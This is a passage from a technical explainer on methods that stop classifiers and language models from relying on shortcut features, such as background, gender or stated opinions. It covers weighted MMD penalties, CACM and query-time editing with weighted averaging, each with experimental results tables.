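Makar and colleagues first tested the method on images of gulls and warblers pasted onto water and land backgrounds, with 90% of the birds on their usual background. Over 20 repetitions, the weighted penalty gave better ranking scores than the other methods, especially when the correlation between bird and background differed greatly between training and test. A strict penalty without weights produced stable but poor predictions, as the theory implies. The penalty also helped when bird and background were independent in training. There was no correlation to remove in that case, so the result supports the argument about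 overfitting.

The second test used the chest X-rays described earlier, with a training sample in which sex predicted pneumonia. In the shifted test set, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives ranking scores averaged over five repetitions.

| Method | Test data as in training | Sex and pneumonia independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
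| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The combination lost 0.10 under the shift, compared with 0.17 for weights alone. One plausible reason is that a larger weight, like an extra copy, adds no new exceptions to the sample, so a network can still memorise the few already there.

Ordinary training should do best when the test data resemble the training data, but it scored only 0.71 there, with a standard error of 0.06. The training was probably unstable, so the other methods may help less than they appear to in the table.

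The conditional penalty also fits this graph but did worse than the weighted one. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting a small batch by label leaves too few examples in each group to estimate the MMD reliably. Veitch and colleagues, who had good results with the conditional penalty, used batches of 1,024.

Both approaches require shape and background to be independent within each class. They are no longer independent if annotators reject photographs whose outline and background are both misleading. A rule that uses only shape then recognises a larger share of the cows on sand than of those on grass, so it fails the conditional test even though it ignores the background. Weighting does not solve this, and either penalty would discourage the use of shape.

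### Choosing among many recorded attributes

The method of Makar and colleagues assumes a single known shortcut with two values, but medical records contain dozens of attributes. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) extends the method to such data. Its example is diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Camera quality affects the photograph and may be correlated with the disease, so it can act as a shortcut. High sugar intake can cause the disease but probably has no separate effect on the photograph, so there is no need to protect the classifier against it.

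Zheng and Makar first drop every attribute that is independent of the label given the other attributes. Of the rest, they keep those that are not independent of the image given the label and the other attributes. Conditional independence tests are unreliable for inputs as large as images, so Zheng and Makar train a model to predict the attributes from the image and test its outputs instead.

Dropping attributes also makes overlap easier to achieve. With ten two-valued attributes, each label would have to occur with all 1,024 combinations of values, but with two attributes there are only four combinations.

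P(y, z) is hard to estimate directly when there are many attributes or when they are continuous. Zheng and Makar shuffle the labels, which breaks their link to the attributes, and train a second classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of label and attributes from real ones. Each pair's weight is the odds that it is shuffled. For example, cows on sand make up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so the odds are 5, the same weight as before.

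### Shortcuts of different causal types

One data set can contain several shortcuts that are linked to the label in different ways. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) worked out which conditions apply for such data sets in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their main graph, the stable features cause the label. For example, the text of a review causes its helpfulness votes.

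| Link between attribute and label | Stable features independent of the attribute outright? | Independent given the label? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The label produces the attribute | No | Yes |
| Common cause | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes |

Neither condition holds in every row. Kaur and colleagues prove that a method with one fixed condition cannot produce a risk-invariant predictor for every type of link, even when the data contain only one shortcut. This problem does not arise in the cows and camels example because, however the background is linked to the label in the anticausal graph, shape and background are independent given the label.

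The stable features may also differ between environments, for instance if one hospital treats more women. In that case, the conditions hold only within each environment.

Kaur and colleagues' method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), requires the user to specify each attribute's type and adds the matching MMD penalty. They tested it on three data sets, with one changing attribute and with two. In Coloured MNIST, they also rotated the digits by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test. They varied the lighting and camera angle in photographs of toys, and added weather effects to Waterbirds. The table gives test accuracy, and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

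| Data | Ordinary training | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: lighting and angle | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

CACM did best in every row, but 54.1% is hardly better than guessing between two classes. It also used more information than most of the other methods, which were given the environment of each image but not its colour or lighting. Kaur and colleagues tuned all the methods on data that resembled the test set, and people would not have such data before using a classifier in a new setting.

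Comparing penalties on the toys gives more direct evidence that the graph matters. The label was linked to the lighting, and the environments contained different toys, so the correct penalty conditions on both label and environment. This penalty gave 85.4% accuracy. Conditioning only on the label gave 79.7%, only on the environment 76.2%, and on neither 72.7%. The wrong penalties still did better than ordinary training when their strength was well tuned, but accuracy fell below 40% as the strength increased. In the task with two attributes, swapping the attributes' types reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%.

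Data can show whether an attribute is correlated with the label, but usually not why. Kaur and colleagues had to use their own judgement to classify negation in MNLI as an effect of the label, and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments as linked to toxicity by a common cause. Their image experiments covered only attributes that the label causes or that are unrelated to it. They tested common causes and selection on a small synthetic task, where neither of two fixed penalties was best for every type of link.

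### Editing the shortcut after training

All these methods change how a network is trained, so they are little use to someone who can only query a finished language model. In 2023, researchers began correcting particular shortcuts when querying the model, for example by averaging its answers over different orders of multiple-choice options, or by having it rewrite a question without the user's opinion. In 2024, Cotta and Maddison proposed replacing any named shortcut with random values and combining the answers. In October 2026, Matton and colleagues derived the best way to combine them.

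Their procedure has three steps. For a biography, where the label is the person's occupation and the shortcut is gender, they are:

1. An editing program writes one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, here one about a man and one about a woman.
2. The language model gives the probability of the label for each version.
3. The method takes a weighted average of these probabilities.

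In symbols, if M is the model's probability and x_z is the text with the shortcut set to z,

f(x) = Σ over z of w_z(x) · M(x_z)

The person's original gender does not affect the result as long as it does not affect the weights, because every biography goes through the same two versions.

The best weight for a version is P(z | C) in the training data, the probability of that shortcut value given the stable content. In the earlier example with photographs, the best predictor on the training distribution sees a cow-like outline and gives a 97.3% chance of a cow if the background is grass and 30.8% if it is sand. Of the training photographs with that outline, 74% have grass. The weighted average is therefore 0.74 × 97.3% + 0.26 × 30.8% = 80%, which is the correct probability given the outline alone. Equal weights would give 64%.

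Equal weights therefore make the prediction too cautious, but they do not change the ranking of cases. Under the graph, setting the shortcut to z adds the same λ(z) to the log-odds of every text. Stronger stable evidence for a label therefore raises every term in the average, which raises the average too. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights give the same ranking, and thus the same ranking score, as the best risk-invariant predictor. The probabilities may still be badly calibrated.

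Putting all the weight on one version can cause a large calibration error. In the training data for judging math solutions, the neutral-sounding opinion "I'm unsure" was 19 times as common with correct solutions as with incorrect ones. Using only this version would raise a probability of 50% to 95%. In models trained only to predict the label, it gave a calibration error of 0.451, compared with 0.155 for equal weights, although the ranking scores were almost the same (0.673 and 0.676).

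### Estimating the weights without training data

Users of a finished model usually don't have its training data, so they cannot calculate P(z | C). But a language model also assigns a probability to the text. If most attorneys in the training data were men, a model that had learned this would give a higher probability to a typical attorney's biography with "he" than with "she". Matton and colleagues divide each version's probability by the total for all versions and use the results as weights.

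For these weights to be correct, the model's text probabilities must also match the training distribution, and the versions must differ in probability only because of the shortcut. An awkward rewrite would get too little weight because its awkwardness also lowers its probability.

Matton and colleagues therefore use a batch of unlabelled texts to decide between these weights and equal ones. They choose equal weights if any of three things happens:

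- Editing changes the log-odds by less than 0.5 on average, so the choice of weights hardly matters.
- One version typically gets more than 80% of the weight, which may be a sign of a poor editor.
- The weights do not follow the predictions closely enough (a rank correlation below 0.5). If the model associates men with attorneys, the male version should get more weight when the job description suggests an attorney.

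They set these thresholds before running the tests and did not adjust them afterwards.

### Results on two tasks and six models

Matton and colleagues tested the method on the math and occupation tasks described earlier, using six language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Some models learned to predict only the label, and others the text as well. The table gives average ranking scores on the reversed test data.

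| Method | Math, label only | Math, text and label | Occupation, label only | Occupation, text and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.077 | 0.062 | 0.378 | 0.271 |
| Equal weights | 0.676 | 0.700 | 0.945 | 0.913 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.814 | 0.930 |
| Automatic choice of weights | 0.676 | 0.725 | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.945 | 0.938 |

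Weighting by text probabilities did better than equal weighting only when the models had learned to predict the text, which is when the assumption behind the weighting is most plausible. In the occupation task, it also reduced those models' calibration error from 0.176 to 0.051.

Editing was about as good as training on balanced data in the occupation task. In the math task, models trained only on the label had a ranking score of 0.676 with equal weights, compared with 0.791 after balanced training. The ranking result implies that the two scores would be equal if each model's probabilities matched its training distribution. The gap disappeared when the researchers weakened the shortcut in training, so that 75% instead of 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion that they were incorrect. Equal weights then scored 0.796 and balanced training 0.790. The strong shortcut probably kept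 the models from learning to check the mathematics, and editing the input cannot make up for that.

In the other math column, weights from text probabilities outperformed balanced training. Matton and colleagues suggest that these weights contain a second prediction of the label. If the model gives a higher probability to the opinion "correct" after a sound solution, the weight is evidence that the solution is sound.

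Editing also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On the reversed math data, their average ranking score was 0.113 without editing, because they tended to agree with the stated opinion. Editing with equal weights raised it to 0.609, compared with 0.552 for Cotta and Maddison's 2024 method. In the occupation task, the scores were 0.762 without editing, 0.792 with equal weights and 0.777 with Cotta and Maddison's method.

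When the shortcut still worked as it had in training, equal weights scored lower than the unedited models trained on the label, with 0.676 versus 0.964 on math and 0.945 versus 0.992 on occupation.

The occupation results may be somewhat optimistic. The data contained too few male paralegals for a reversed test set, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Opus, to change the gender in other biographies. At least 228 of the 276 biographies of male paralegals in the test set were originally about women. The same model then made the edits for the method under test, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on text that is harder to edit.

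Even perfect edits to the text cannot correct an error in the graph. If female attorneys practise family law more often than male attorneys, the job description depends on gender even among attorneys, so λ(z) varies between descriptions and the ranking result no longer holds. Changing names and pronouns would leave "family law" in the text, and the model could still use it as a clue to gender.

As with the earlier methods, the user also has to name the shortcut and list its values. Equal weights require only the model's label probabilities, but the other weights require the probability of the whole text, which many commercial services do not provide. Some shortcuts are hard to edit. Replacing "he" with "she" is simple, but Veitch and colleagues noted in 2021 that it is hard to change a document's sentiment automatically. Their own test swapped adjectives from fixed lists, which changes only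 part of what a review expresses.
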